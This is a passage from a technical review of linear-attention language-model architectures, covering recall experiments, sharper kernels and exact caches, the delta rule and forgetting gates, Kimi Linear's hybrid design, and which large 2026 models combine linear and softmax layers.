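Among the recurrent models, only DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, trained as reliably as the Transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that Mamba's decay makes its training less reliable by shrinking the gradient that reaches distant tokens. In MQAR experiments from 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto also found that plain linear attention, without decay, learned faster than versions with decay and learned to recall up to a limit set by its state size.

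*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) examines a change to how a recurrent model reads its memory, which an earlier study had credited with dramatically improving recall. It finds that the share of runs that solve a noisy recall test within a fixed budget depends strongly on optimisation, so it is uncertain whether rankings from small tests hold under the schedules and batch sizes of larger models.

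*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) separates storage from learning more directly. Its recurrent models recalled 32 competing pairs with at least 99% accuracy. When the task had only four pairs but placed irrelevant tokens between them and the query, all 45 training runs stayed at chance, between 1.4% and 2.3%. Since the state can hold 32 pairs, the four pairs did not exceed its capacity.

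A curriculum, which orders training from easy to hard, made success more likely. The same research group used one when converting attention models into recurrent ones, lengthening the distance between pair and query only while accuracy held up. All three runs with this rule reached 94% to 99% accuracy, while only one of three partly succeeded without it. At 8 billion parameters, two of three runs succeeded.

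## Sharper kernels and exact caches

Better training lets a linear model use more of its state, but crosstalk between overlapping keys remains. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 change how the memory is read. Some replace the inner product with a function that separates keys better, and others store certain key-value pairs outside the shared matrix.

### Squaring the inner product

Squaring shrinks small inner products much more than large ones. If a query has an inner product of 1 with its own key and 0.2 with another key, squaring leaves the 1 unchanged and turns the 0.2 into 0.04. In July 2026, Ghriss and Chakraborty built a family of feature maps called KATA on this idea.

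The squared weight still fits in a fixed-size state. For keys with two entries,

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂)² = q₁²·k₁² + (√2q₁q₂)·(√2k₁k₂) + q₂²·k₂²

which is an inner product of three features of the query and three of the key. A key with p entries has p(p+1)/2 such features, so 64 entries become 2,080. The model computes them from the same key and needs no extra parameters. The weights cannot be negative, which makes normalisation safe, but a key and its negative become indistinguishable.

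Ghriss and Chakraborty compare the energy of the signal with that of the crosstalk for N unit-length keys, each with p entries, whose overlaps are all equal and as small as possible. The ratio of signal to crosstalk is p/(N − p) for the plain inner product and p²(N − 1)/(N − p)² for its square. For 1,000 keys with 64 entries each, the ratios are 0.07 and 4.7. With 64 entries, the ratio falls below 1 once there are more than 128 keys for the plain inner product, or more than about 4,200 for its square.

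The figure of 4,200 is unattainable because at most p(p+1)/2 keys, here 2,080, can have equal overlaps. Random keys give a more realistic estimate. The fourth power of their overlap averages 3/(p(p+2)), so signal and crosstalk are equal at about 1,400 pairs, compared with 65 for plain linear attention. That is about 22 times as many pairs in a state 32 times as large.

The weights stay diffuse: among 1,000 random keys with 64 entries each, the matching key gets only about 6% of the total squared weight. Recall can still work because the crosstalk from unrelated values largely cancels. The exponentially many keys mentioned in the paper's abstract are keys whose overlaps stay below a fixed tolerance. The capacity theorem still limits exact recall to as many keys as there are features.

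In the MQAR test, the models were trained on sequences of up to 256 tokens and 64 pairs. The table shows their accuracy at 4,096 tokens, 16 times the longest training length. Gated DeltaNet is a linear model that combines the delta rule with decay.

| Model | Numbers in state or cache | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 1,048,576 | 1.000 |
| Squared features | 266,240 | 0.985 |
| Squared features with delta rule | 266,240 | 0.999 |
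| Squared features, compressed | 67,584 | 0.958 |
| Gated DeltaNet, wide heads | 65,536 | 0.419 |
| Gated DeltaNet, standard heads | 8,192 | 0.170 |

The compressed version and the wide Gated DeltaNet have states of nearly equal size, so state size alone does not explain the result. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because Ghriss and Chakraborty tried only three learning rates and recurrent models often work at only a few. The result also depends on leaving out position encoding. With rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates queries and keys according to their position, softmax attention fell to 0.012 and a KATA variant to 0.003.

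### Squared features in language models

The results were more mixed in language models with 340 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens. In the recall test, the model had to find a random 128-bit identifier (a UUID) in a long distracting text. The split version of KATA squares the inner products of the two halves of a key separately, which halves the state.

| Model | Wikitext perplexity | UUID recall, 1,000 tokens | UUID recall, 2,000 tokens | Training speed, tokens per second per GPU |
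|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 27.6 | 95.6% | 93.0% | 188,000 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 28.4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 144,000 |
| KATA, full | 29.1 | 75.8% | 45.8% | 190,000 |
| KATA, full, with delta rule | 28.1 | 90.8% | 58.4% | 77,000 |
| KATA, split | 30.0 | 91.0% | 61.6% | 190,000 |

KATA recalled far more identifiers than Gated DeltaNet, but without the delta rule it predicted ordinary text slightly worse. The split version recalled more than the full one despite having half the state. Ghriss and Chakraborty attribute this to learning, since two 32-dimensional keys seem easier to train than one 64-dimensional key. On facts from regulatory documents, full KATA scored 6.1%, Gated DeltaNet 6.0%, and softmax attention 17.0%.

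With 16 heads of 64 entries, the full KATA state has about 2.1 million numbers per layer, as many as a softmax cache after 1,040 tokens, so it saved no memory in the shorter UUID test. It would save memory on longer prompts, but beyond the 2,048 tokens used in training, the KATA models' recall collapsed and Gated DeltaNet did better.

### Kernels that sorting can sum

A kernel is the function that gives each query-key pair its weight. Rux and colleagues avoid the limit on features by using kernels that do not factor. In their September 2026 paper, they propose several, including the Laplace kernel exp(−|s − t|), where the query s and the key t are single numbers.

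The absolute value prevents the kernel from separating into a factor for the query and a factor for the key. If the key is known to be smaller than the query, however, the weight is exp(−s)·exp(t), which does separate. If the key is larger, the weight is exp(s)·exp(−t). Attention with this kernel therefore takes four steps:

1. Sort the keys.
2. Go up the sorted list and keep a running total of exp(t)·v, then go down the list and keep one of exp(−t)·v.
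3. Find each query's place in the list by binary search.
4. Multiply the total from below by exp(−s) and the total from above by exp(s), and add the results.

Repeating the same steps with every value set to 1 gives the denominator. For N tokens, sorting takes about N·log N operations and the sums take a number proportional to N, while softmax attention takes a number proportional to N².

Real keys have many entries, and the Laplace kernel for 64 entries would need 2⁶⁴ separate totals. Rux and colleagues therefore apply the one-dimensional kernel to each entry and add the 64 results. Adding makes selection weaker than multiplying would, because a key that equals the query in half of its entries keeps at least half the weight of a full match, however much the other entries differ. The capacity is still infinite because a model can give all entries of a key the same number and space these numbers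 widely between keys. In their recall test, training produced a suitable arrangement for up to 600 keys.

They timed one forward pass on a single graphics card, in milliseconds:

| Tokens | Additive Laplace, 32-bit | Softmax, 32-bit | FlashAttention, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 4,096 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 16,384 | 20 | 95 | 15 |
| 32,768 | 42 | 379 | 60 |
| 131,072 | 190 | 6,118 | 969 |

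Sorting becomes faster than softmax code of the same precision between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and faster than FlashAttention, the highly optimised standard, between 16,384 and 32,768. The paper reports an earlier crossover of about 2,048 tokens at equal precision, but that figure is for the additive Riesz kernel, which failed the recall test at around 40 keys. Some of FlashAttention's speed advantage comes from its lower precision, which a sorting method could also use.

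The method is not ready for language models. The fast Laplace code cannot compute gradients. Rux and colleagues described a causal version, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, but did not implement it. Sorting also saves no memory, because the method still stores every key and value. Their code's peak memory was about three times that of the 32-bit softmax code.

The full Laplace kernel scored 0.887 on Rux and colleagues' document-retrieval test at 8,192 tokens, about the same as softmax, but it is too slow for practical use. The additive version scored 0.858, so adding over entries probably caused the drop. The sine-and-cosine map did nearly as well with finitely many features, so infinite capacity made little difference on this task.

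### Exact pairs beside the state

A model can also store a few key-value pairs outside the matrix. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) adds a cache of 64 exact pairs to each layer of Gated DeltaNet. The delta rule already computes the difference between each new value and the value the state returns for its key. The cache keeps the pairs that caused the largest corrections to the state, however old they are.

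The first version of the cache barely improved perplexity, because its attention weights were almost uniform. Gated DeltaNet scales queries and keys to length 1, and with the inverse temperature the model had learned, all scores lay between −0.83 and 0.83. If one key matches perfectly and the other 63 are orthogonal to the query, the match gets

exp(0.83) / (exp(0.83) + 63) = 3.5%

of the weight. Even if the other 63 keys all pointed in the opposite direction, it would get less than 8%.

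Cui then normalised the cache's queries and keys to a greater length, adjustable by the model, so that scores ranged up to about 11. In the same example, the match now gets 99.9% of the weight, and it still gets 80% if every other key has a cosine of 0.5 with the query. The state's keys stay at length 1 because the delta rule becomes unstable with long keys.

This rescaling was the largest gain in the design. The table compares models with 46 million parameters.

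| Model | Wikitext perplexity | Recall with 4 facts | Recall with 8 facts | Recall with 16 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 70.2 | 41% | 35% | 31% |
| Cache, scores up to 0.83 | 70.1 | 56% | 41% | 31% |
| Cache, rescaled scores | 59.5 | 77% | 67% | 41% |

Both caches are the same size and use the same rule for choosing pairs, so the improvement comes from sharper reading. This comparison is more direct evidence for the value of sharp weights than the correlation between entropy and recall in the Hedgehog experiments.

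Each cache read also covers the current block of up to 256 tokens, so some of the benefit comes from sharp attention to nearby text. At 340 million parameters, a cache of the 64 most recent pairs lowered perplexity from 27.3 to 25.0, while the selective cache lowered it from 27.3 to 22.9. About half of the gain therefore didn't require selecting old pairs.

Selection mattered more for distant facts. In the easiest retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, 16 times the training length, the selective cache reached 58%, against 24% for a cache of recent pairs and 14% without a cache. UUID recall fell from 96% at 2,000 tokens to 5% at 8,000. Without a cache, Cui's Gated DeltaNet recalled 26% of UUIDs at 2,000 tokens, compared with the 0.4% that Ghriss and Chakraborty measured. Its wider heads give it a state about four times as large, which may explain some of the difference.

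The cache raised total memory use from 0.72 to 0.75 GB. On facts from regulatory documents, it improved accuracy from 11.7% to 20.1%, still less than half the 46.1% of a softmax model. The results at this size come from one training run per model.

### Keeping what the state stores badly

McDermott and colleagues add an exact cache to LoLCATs, the converted Llama model, without training the model further. Their method, LoLA, keeps the latest tokens' key-value pairs in a window. When a pair leaves the window, LoLA computes its self-recall error, the distance between the pair's value and what the state returns for its key. Pairs with large errors go into the cache, and the others go into the state.

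LoLA applies exponential weights to the window and the cache and linear weights to the state, and normalises them all with a single denominator. It rescores the cached pairs at every update because the state has changed. A pair that has entered the state cannot return to the cache.

With 256 recent and 256 selected pairs, passkey recall at about 4,000 tokens rose from 0.6% to 97.4%. With 512 recent pairs, it was only 8.8%. In the 512-token test, selecting pairs by self-recall error gave 99%, compared with 29% for keeping recent pairs. Both versions read their exact pairs with the same exponential weights, so sharp reading helps only if the cache holds the right pair.

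UUIDs needed more space. At 2,000 tokens, recall was 27% with 512 exact pairs and 100% with 1,024, which is about half the prompt.

### Values in separate slots

Direct access attention, which Dennis and colleagues proposed in November 2026, stores each value in a numbered slot. A head turns a key into 12 numbers and uses their signs as a binary address for one of 4,096 slots. With three numbers, for example, (0.9, −0.4, 0.7) gives the address 101, or slot 5. A query with the same signs reads that slot without being compared with the stored keys. If several values share a slot, the query gets their average.

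Signs provide no useful gradient, so training uses a soft version. The weight of a key is the product of one factor per bit,

(1 + tanh(qₐ)·tanh(kₐ)) / 2

where qₐ and kₐ are the numbers behind bit a. As these numbers grow, each factor approaches 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ, so the weights approach those of the slot lookup. An extra loss term pushes the model towards clear addresses. It has to start after the model has learned the task. When Dennis and colleagues applied it from the first step, addresses became fixed before queries and keys agreed, and accuracy stayed at chance.

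With 512 pairs in the prompt, direct access attention always named the right entity, while linear attention did so 34% of the time. Reading its memory took direct access attention 1,694 operations per token, compared with 16,896 for linear attention and 2.1 million for softmax.

Saving computation this way takes more memory. For 22 heads, the full table holds about 3 million numbers, roughly 350 times as many as the linear state and nearly three times as many as the softmax cache at that prompt length. But most slots stay empty. With 128 pairs, a trained model wrote to only 59 of the 4,096 slots in each head, and 6-bit addresses also gave perfect recall.

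Training still compares all pairs of tokens and took 848 minutes at 512 pairs, while softmax took 54. Dennis and colleagues tested only one-layer models on a synthetic task that supplied each cue and its target at a single position. They did not compare their method with the delta rule.

*Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025), from ByteDance, divides the memory more coarsely. It splits the state into several matrices, typically four, and a learned gate selects which of them each token writes to and reads from. Every token also uses one shared matrix. Tokens sent to different matrices can cause crosstalk only in the shared one, but a query sent to the wrong matrix misses its fact. The paper also applies a softmax over the entries of each key, which concentrates the write on a few rows of the state. This softmax compares rows rather than tokens, so it does not make attention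 one-hot.

The matrices share most parameters, so adding more barely increases computation. In models with 2 billion parameters, UUID recall at 8,000 tokens was 62% with multiple matrices, 16% for a similar model with a single matrix, 9% for Gated DeltaNet and 100% for softmax attention.

### Sharper selection or more storage

The table compares the methods for one head with 64-entry keys and values after 4,096 tokens. The sizes follow from each method's formula, with the cache settings described above and 12-bit addresses for direct access.

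| Method | Numbers stored | Effect on selection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 4,096 | None |
| Sparse state expansion, four matrices | About 20,000 | Separates groups of tokens |
| State with Cui's cache | About 45,000 | Sharp among exact pairs |
| LoLA, 512 exact pairs | About 74,000 | Sharp among exact pairs |
| Squared features | About 133,000 | Slightly sharper |
| Direct access attention | About 266,000 | One-hot if each slot has one value |
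| Softmax attention | About 524,000 | Sharp if the score gap is large |
| Sorting kernel | At least 524,000 | Sharp if keys differ in most entries |

Squared features and sparse state expansion mainly add storage. Sorting kernels select more sharply than linear attention, but only by keeping every key-value pair, as softmax does. The exact caches and direct access attention both add storage and sharpen selection. Rescaling the scores in Cui's cache is the only change here that sharpens selection without adding storage.

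The caches need the least memory for near-one-hot selection, but they have to select their pairs before the query arrives. Selecting in advance works best when the prompt contains few facts that the state stores badly. McDermott and colleagues tested LoLA with 896 exact pairs on ten harder tests at 4,000 tokens, including retrieval among many keys and variable tracking. It averaged 45%, compared with 7% when all 896 pairs were recent ones and 92% for the original Llama model. On the hardest multi-key test, LoLA scored 8% and Llama 98%.

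## Kimi Linear, which overwrites memory and keeps some softmax layers

An exact cache keeps a few key-value pairs out of the shared matrix. Most large models with linear attention use two other repairs: they overwrite old entries in the matrix instead of only adding to them, and they keep softmax attention in some layers. Kimi Linear, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does both. Zhang, Lin and colleagues say in *Kimi Linear* (2025) that the model is the first hybrid of linear and softmax attention to outperform full softmax attention in fair comparisons.

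### Overwriting instead of adding

Plain linear attention adds each new key-value pair to the state regardless of what the state already holds. Suppose Ben's extension is 20 and later changes to 50. Both writes use the same key, so looking up Ben returns their sum, 70, instead of 50.

The delta rule looks up the key before it writes. It treats the difference between the value the state returns and the new value as an error, and takes one step of gradient descent to reduce it. For the pair kₜ and vₜ, the squared error is

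½|Sᵀkₜ − vₜ|²

and its gradient with respect to S is kₜ(Sᵀkₜ − vₜ)ᵀ. A step of size βₜ from the previous state gives

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The model computes βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the key has length 1, looking it up now returns (1 − βₜ) times the old value plus βₜ times the new one. Ben's key returns 50 when βₜ = 1 and 35 when βₜ = 0.5.

Multiplying out the update separates erasing from writing:

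Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The first term removes part of what the state holds under the key, and the second adds the new value.

### Less crosstalk with the same weights

The delta rule is plain linear attention, except that it stores the correction βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ) instead of the value vₜ. A later query q still gives this entry the weight q·kₜ, so the weights are no sharper. Crosstalk does shrink if the corrections are smaller than the values.

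Two unit-length keys at an angle of 60 degrees have an inner product of 0.5. If the memory holds 10 under the first key, reading it with the second key returns 5. To store 20 under the second key, the delta rule with β = 1 therefore adds only 15.

| Method | Stored under key 1 | Stored under key 2 | Key 1 returns | Key 2 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 10 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Delta rule, one pass | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
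| Delta rule, two passes | 2.5 | 18.75 | 11.9 | 20 |

The state now returns the latest pair's value exactly, but writing that pair disturbed the earlier one. Each further pass over the two pairs cuts the remaining error to a quarter of its previous size, so the state approaches a matrix that returns both values exactly. But a language model reads its prompt only once, so it gets these extra passes only if the text repeats the pairs.

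Even unlimited passes guarantee exact read-outs only if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. Three keys in a plane are never linearly independent, so no update rule can make their read-outs exact for three unrelated values.

With many random keys, the delta rule stops crosstalk from growing. Each write with β = 1 clears the state along the new key and then adds one value. If the values have length 1, the energy of a read-out therefore stays at or below about 1, however many pairs the model has written. Plain addition, by contrast, produces a crosstalk energy of 7.8 for 1,000 pairs in 128 dimensions.

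Each later write with an unrelated key removes, on average, 1/128 of what remains of a stored value. That value's weight falls to 0.68 after 50 more pairs, 0.37 after 128 and 0.02 after 500. The delta rule so favours recent pairs even without a separate mechanism for forgetting.

### Memory as online regression

The derivation treats storing key-value pairs as a regression problem, with the keys as inputs and the values as labels. Wang and colleagues call this test-time regression because the layer fits a new regression for every prompt. They classify sequence layers by how each one solves the regression problem.

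The best matrix minimises the sum of the squared errors over all pairs. Computing it exactly requires inverting a matrix that records how the entries of the keys vary together. Plain linear attention skips the inversion and takes a single gradient step from zero, as in in-context regression. That step is optimal only when the keys are orthonormal. The delta rule takes one gradient step as each pair arrives, starting from the previous state. Signal processing engineers have long used this procedure under the names Widrow–Hoff and least mean squares.

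The same view explains forgetting, because giving old pairs less weight in the sum of squared errors changes the plain update into one that multiplies the state by a number below 1 before each write. Softmax attention is also a form of regression, the kernel smoothing that Collins and colleagues studied.

### A dispute about memorisation

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) studies layers that contain a small neural network and update it by gradient descent on key-value pairs. It reports that better memorisation of the pairs does not improve these layers, although it should if they work by memorising pairs. DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, is the special case in which the network is a single matrix and the loss is the squared error.

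More gradient steps per update fitted the pairs better but made the models' predictions worse. Liu and colleagues then retrained models with gradient ascent, which makes the fit worse on purpose, and in another test replaced the queries with the keys. Neither change did much harm:

| Version | Perplexity of a language model | Accuracy of an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 79.34% |
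| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 79.18% |

They conclude that the layers mix features in a learned way rather than store and retrieve pairs. They also prove that these layers can be rewritten as a form of linear attention, even when they contain a multi-layer network.

The gradient-ascent result does not directly apply to the delta rule. The language model in the experiment used a loss based on the inner product of output and value. Reversing the sign of that loss has the same effect as negating the stored values, which the rest of the model can learn to undo. Under the delta rule, ascent would also change the erasing factor I − βkkᵀ to I + βkkᵀ. With β = 1, each new write under a key would then double what the state already held under that key.

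The query result is harder to explain away, since a lookup without a meaningful query should fail. It suggests that these particular layers did little lookup. But perplexity averages over all tokens, and only a few per cent of them depend on recalling a rare pair. Liu and colleagues also tested neither DeltaNet nor KDA, the linear layer in Kimi Linear. The regression view therefore correctly describes what the update computes, but recall tests are needed to determine whether a trained model uses the state as a lookup table.

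### Forgetting gates

The delta rule removes an old value only when a similar key arrives, so a key-value pair from an earlier topic can stay in the state and cause crosstalk after it is no longer useful. Gated DeltaNet therefore multiplies the whole state by a forgetting gate α between 0 and 1 before each update. The gate depends on the current token, so a model can keep nearly everything within a paragraph and clear the state when the topic changes.

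KDA replaces this single number with a separate gate for each of the key's 128 entries, which *Kimi Linear* calls channels. One row of the state can then hold information for a long time while another replaces its contents quickly.

Both designs still use a single number, β, to set how much to erase and how much to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) sets these amounts separately, with an erase gate b for the key's entries and a write gate w for the value's entries. In the table, S is the previous state, Diag(α) is a diagonal matrix of gates, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

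| Layer | New state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + kvᵀ |
| DeltaNet | (I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | (I − βkkᵀ)αS + βkvᵀ |
| KDA | (I − βkkᵀ)Diag(α)S + βkvᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | (I − k(b⊙k)ᵀ)Diag(α)S + k(w⊙v)ᵀ |

Setting every entry of b and w to β turns the last row into KDA. Later proposals loosen the rule further. For example, *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) adds a second direction along which the layer can erase.

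*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compared the four delta-rule layers in models with 350 million parameters, each trained on 15 billion tokens. KDA reached the lowest loss when trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, while Gated DeltaNet trained fastest. Adding softmax layers generally lowered the loss further but slowed training.

Forgetting makes distant facts harder to recall because each new token multiplies the stored values by another gate. With a constant gate of 0.99, a stored value keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. To keep half its strength over 100,000 tokens, the gate would have to average 0.999993. This fading hurts recall because older pairs fade more than newer ones. A new pair at full strength whose key overlaps with the query by only 0.1 would outweigh the matching pair from 1,000 tokens earlier by more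 than 2,000 to 1.

Separate gates reduce this trade-off. Suppose half of a key's squared length lies in channels with a gate of 0.9999 and the other half in channels with a gate of 0.99. After 1,000 tokens, looking up the key still returns 45% of the value, if no later write has disturbed it. But the model can distinguish old facts only by the slowly decaying channels, so it has about half as many dimensions for distant recall.

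### Three linear layers for every softmax layer

Kimi Linear describes long-context retrieval as the main bottleneck of pure linear attention, so its model repeats a block of three KDA layers and one softmax layer. The softmax layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses each token's key and value but keeps an entry for every token. Only a quarter of the layers need this cache, so it is up to 75% smaller than if every layer used MLA.

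The softmax layers have no position encoding. The KDA layers supply information about order, since their gates make a token's influence depend on how long ago it appeared.

To choose the ratio, the Kimi team trained 16-layer models with the same amount of computation. The validation data differed considerably from the training data.

| KDA layers per softmax layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
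|---|---|---|
| 0 (softmax only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Models with one and three linear layers per softmax layer perform almost equally well, so three is preferable because it needs fewer computing resources. The comparison includes no model made only of KDA layers.

### The comparison with full attention

For the main comparison, the team trained three models, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. One used MLA in every layer, one combined MLA with Gated DeltaNet, and one was Kimi Linear. All three used the same training recipe and 1.4 trillion tokens of data. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with short prompts, the MLA model scored 47.2, the Gated DeltaNet model 47.9 and Kimi Linear 51.0.

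The next table shows results on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. RULER is a set of synthetic tests, including some where the model must find hidden facts. In MRCR, the model must retrieve one particular reply from a long conversation that contains several similar ones. The fourth column shows results for a version of Kimi Linear whose softmax layers use rotary position encoding.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid, rotary | Kimi Linear |
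|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA (finding code) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear did best on the tests closest to recall. Full attention was ahead on LongBench v2 and Frames, contrary to the abstract's statement that Kimi Linear wins on all evaluated tasks. The advantage also depended on position encoding. With rotary encoding, the hybrid's average fell below full attention's, so KDA alone does not account for the gain.

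At a context of one million tokens, Kimi Linear generated text up to six times as fast as the full-attention model and processed the prompt 2.9 times as fast. At 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the two took about the same time to process a prompt.

The team tested KDA without softmax layers only on small synthetic tasks. In two-layer models with two heads per layer, KDA had the highest accuracy on MQAR at lengths from 256 to 2,048 tokens and learned faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, which has a forgetting gate but no delta rule, failed. The team searched over several learning rates, but Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments with the original Mamba showed that such a search can easily miss the few rates that work.

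### Why a few softmax layers can be enough

Retrieval in a language model depends on a small number of heads, so most layers can do without sharp attention. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced retrieval to pairs of heads. A gather head collects a segment's content into its last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head compares these summaries and passes on the relevant one.

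They found the mechanism with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the model answers with a letter. The gather head summarises each option in the line break that follows it. At the word "Answer:", the aggregate head attends to the summary of the right option, which includes its letter.

Bick and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B until only those needed for MMLU remained, then disabled one head at a time. MMLU accuracy fell from 66% to 24% without the gather head and to 26% without the aggregate head, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on knowledge tests, which do not require picking a letter, stayed at 39%. In the complete model, other heads partly compensated for the disabled one. Its accuracy at looking up one of 20 pairs in a list fell from 86% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

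Recurrent models learned the same two steps but carried them out less sharply. Their aggregate heads attended to the right summary but also to its neighbours, so the models needed more of these heads and still got weaker results. The shortened Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score, a shortened model based on Mamba-2 needed two to keep 95%, and one based on the original Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

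Hybrid models rely on softmax attention for the second step. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Bick and colleagues disabled nine of its attention heads, but only at the last token, where the model picks its answer. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%.

They also tested the reverse. They trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one by one. The resulting model scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for the original. Putting back Llama's layer 17, which contains two strong aggregate heads, raised accuracy to 50%. Putting back only one of these heads raised it to 44%. Most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

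This division of labour fits what each kind of attention does well. Gathering a segment is close to averaging over neighbouring tokens, which works even with diffuse weights, while choosing among summaries requires a large weight on one of them. But a single softmax layer closed only half of the gap, and choosing among four options is easier than finding one fact among thousands. The experiments used Mamba layers, so they do not show how well the delta rule could choose among summaries.

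### What current models use

Several large open models of 2026 follow this design. Moonshot's K2.5 used MLA in all 61 layers (LMSYS, 2026), but Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. According to SemiAnalysis's summary of its configuration file, K3 uses softmax attention in every fourth layer up to layer 92 and in layer 93, the last.

Alibaba's Qwen models have combined Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). The largest, Qwen3.8, has 2.4 trillion parameters and 92 layers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026 as a preview of the next generation, starts with one full softmax layer in every four. The Qwen team replaces these layers with sparse attention late in training, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Sparse attention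 uses a low-compute scoring step to select blocks of the context and attends only to those.

The finished version of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another Chinese developer, never uses full attention. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, it has 34 KDA layers and 11 layers that combine MLA with sparse attention.

| Model | Linear layers | Remaining layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 full softmax |
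| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet, three in four | Full softmax |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated DeltaNet, three in four | Sparse, after full softmax earlier in training |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 KDA | 11 sparse |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5's perplexity rises more than 35,000-fold when its linear layers are removed and about 82-fold when its softmax layers are removed. The linear layers are evidently essential, but they make up three quarters of the layers, so removing them is a larger change than removing the softmax layers, which make up the other quarter. The experiment also measured perplexity rather than recall.

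### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax tried a hybrid early and gave it up. 李 (2026) recounts in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, a Chinese-language history of these designs, that a purely linear model with about 15 billion parameters performed nearly as well as a Transformer. Larger models had trouble finding details in long texts, so MiniMax added softmax layers back. MiniMax-01, released in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, had seven linear layers for each softmax layer, a design the company chose after about 3,700 training experiments. In October 2025 it returned to softmax attention in every layer with M2, and in June 2026 it moved to sparse attention with M3. At one million tokens, M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token.

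In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, the head of pretraining for M2, writes that the earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale turned out to be clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts in sequence. The team designed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether the test would still predict performance in larger models, or what other weaknesses the hybrid had.

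Sun's other reasons concern engineering. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and it lacked mature support for reusing the stored beginning of a prompt and for speculative decoding, in which a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them. Sun considers these problems solvable. Scholak (2025), whose team builds hybrid models, likewise objects in *Trouble in LA LA Land* to reading the post as a rejection of efficient attention.

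The published measurements for M2 compare full attention with a hybrid that uses sliding windows, in which some layers attend only to the most recent tokens, so they do not test linear attention. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that both versions scored 99 on two RULER tests at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72 on a test of finding the most common words in a long list, which requires counting across the whole prompt rather than looking up one fact.

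MiniMax had also tried, and failed, to convert a trained model to sliding windows. Sun attributes the failure to retrieval heads and induction heads, which form early in training and hardly change afterwards. Keeping those heads on full attention would help, but the team found it nearly impossible to identify all of them. Bick and colleagues' results make this strategy look more promising, but they looked for the heads behind a few specific tests, while a company has to preserve every ability its users rely on.

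### What adoption shows about linear attention

The spread of hybrids shows that linear layers can replace most softmax layers in very large models without an obvious loss of quality, and that the savings on long prompts are large enough for companies to accept a more complicated design. It is weak evidence about pure linear attention, because Kimi K3, the Qwen models and GLM-5.3-Flash all keep a way to reach individual earlier tokens in about a quarter of their layers. If such a model scores well on recall, we can't tell from the score how much its linear layers contributed.

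The move to sparse attention does not change this. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash reduce the computation in their selecting layers, and M3 also saves computation by selecting, so all three keep selection. The developers' choices also reflect what current hardware and software handle well, as MiniMax's reasons show, so they are not proof that a purely linear model of this size must fail.

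## Language models trained to recall

In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto tested purely linear language models, which have no softmax layers to help with retrieval. They asked whether these models recall poorly because their state is too small or because they do not learn to use it during training. Their evidence suggests that the problem is mostly training. A single linear layer learned to recall thousands of pairs when trained to do so, but a language model built from layers of the same size copied poorly from its own context.

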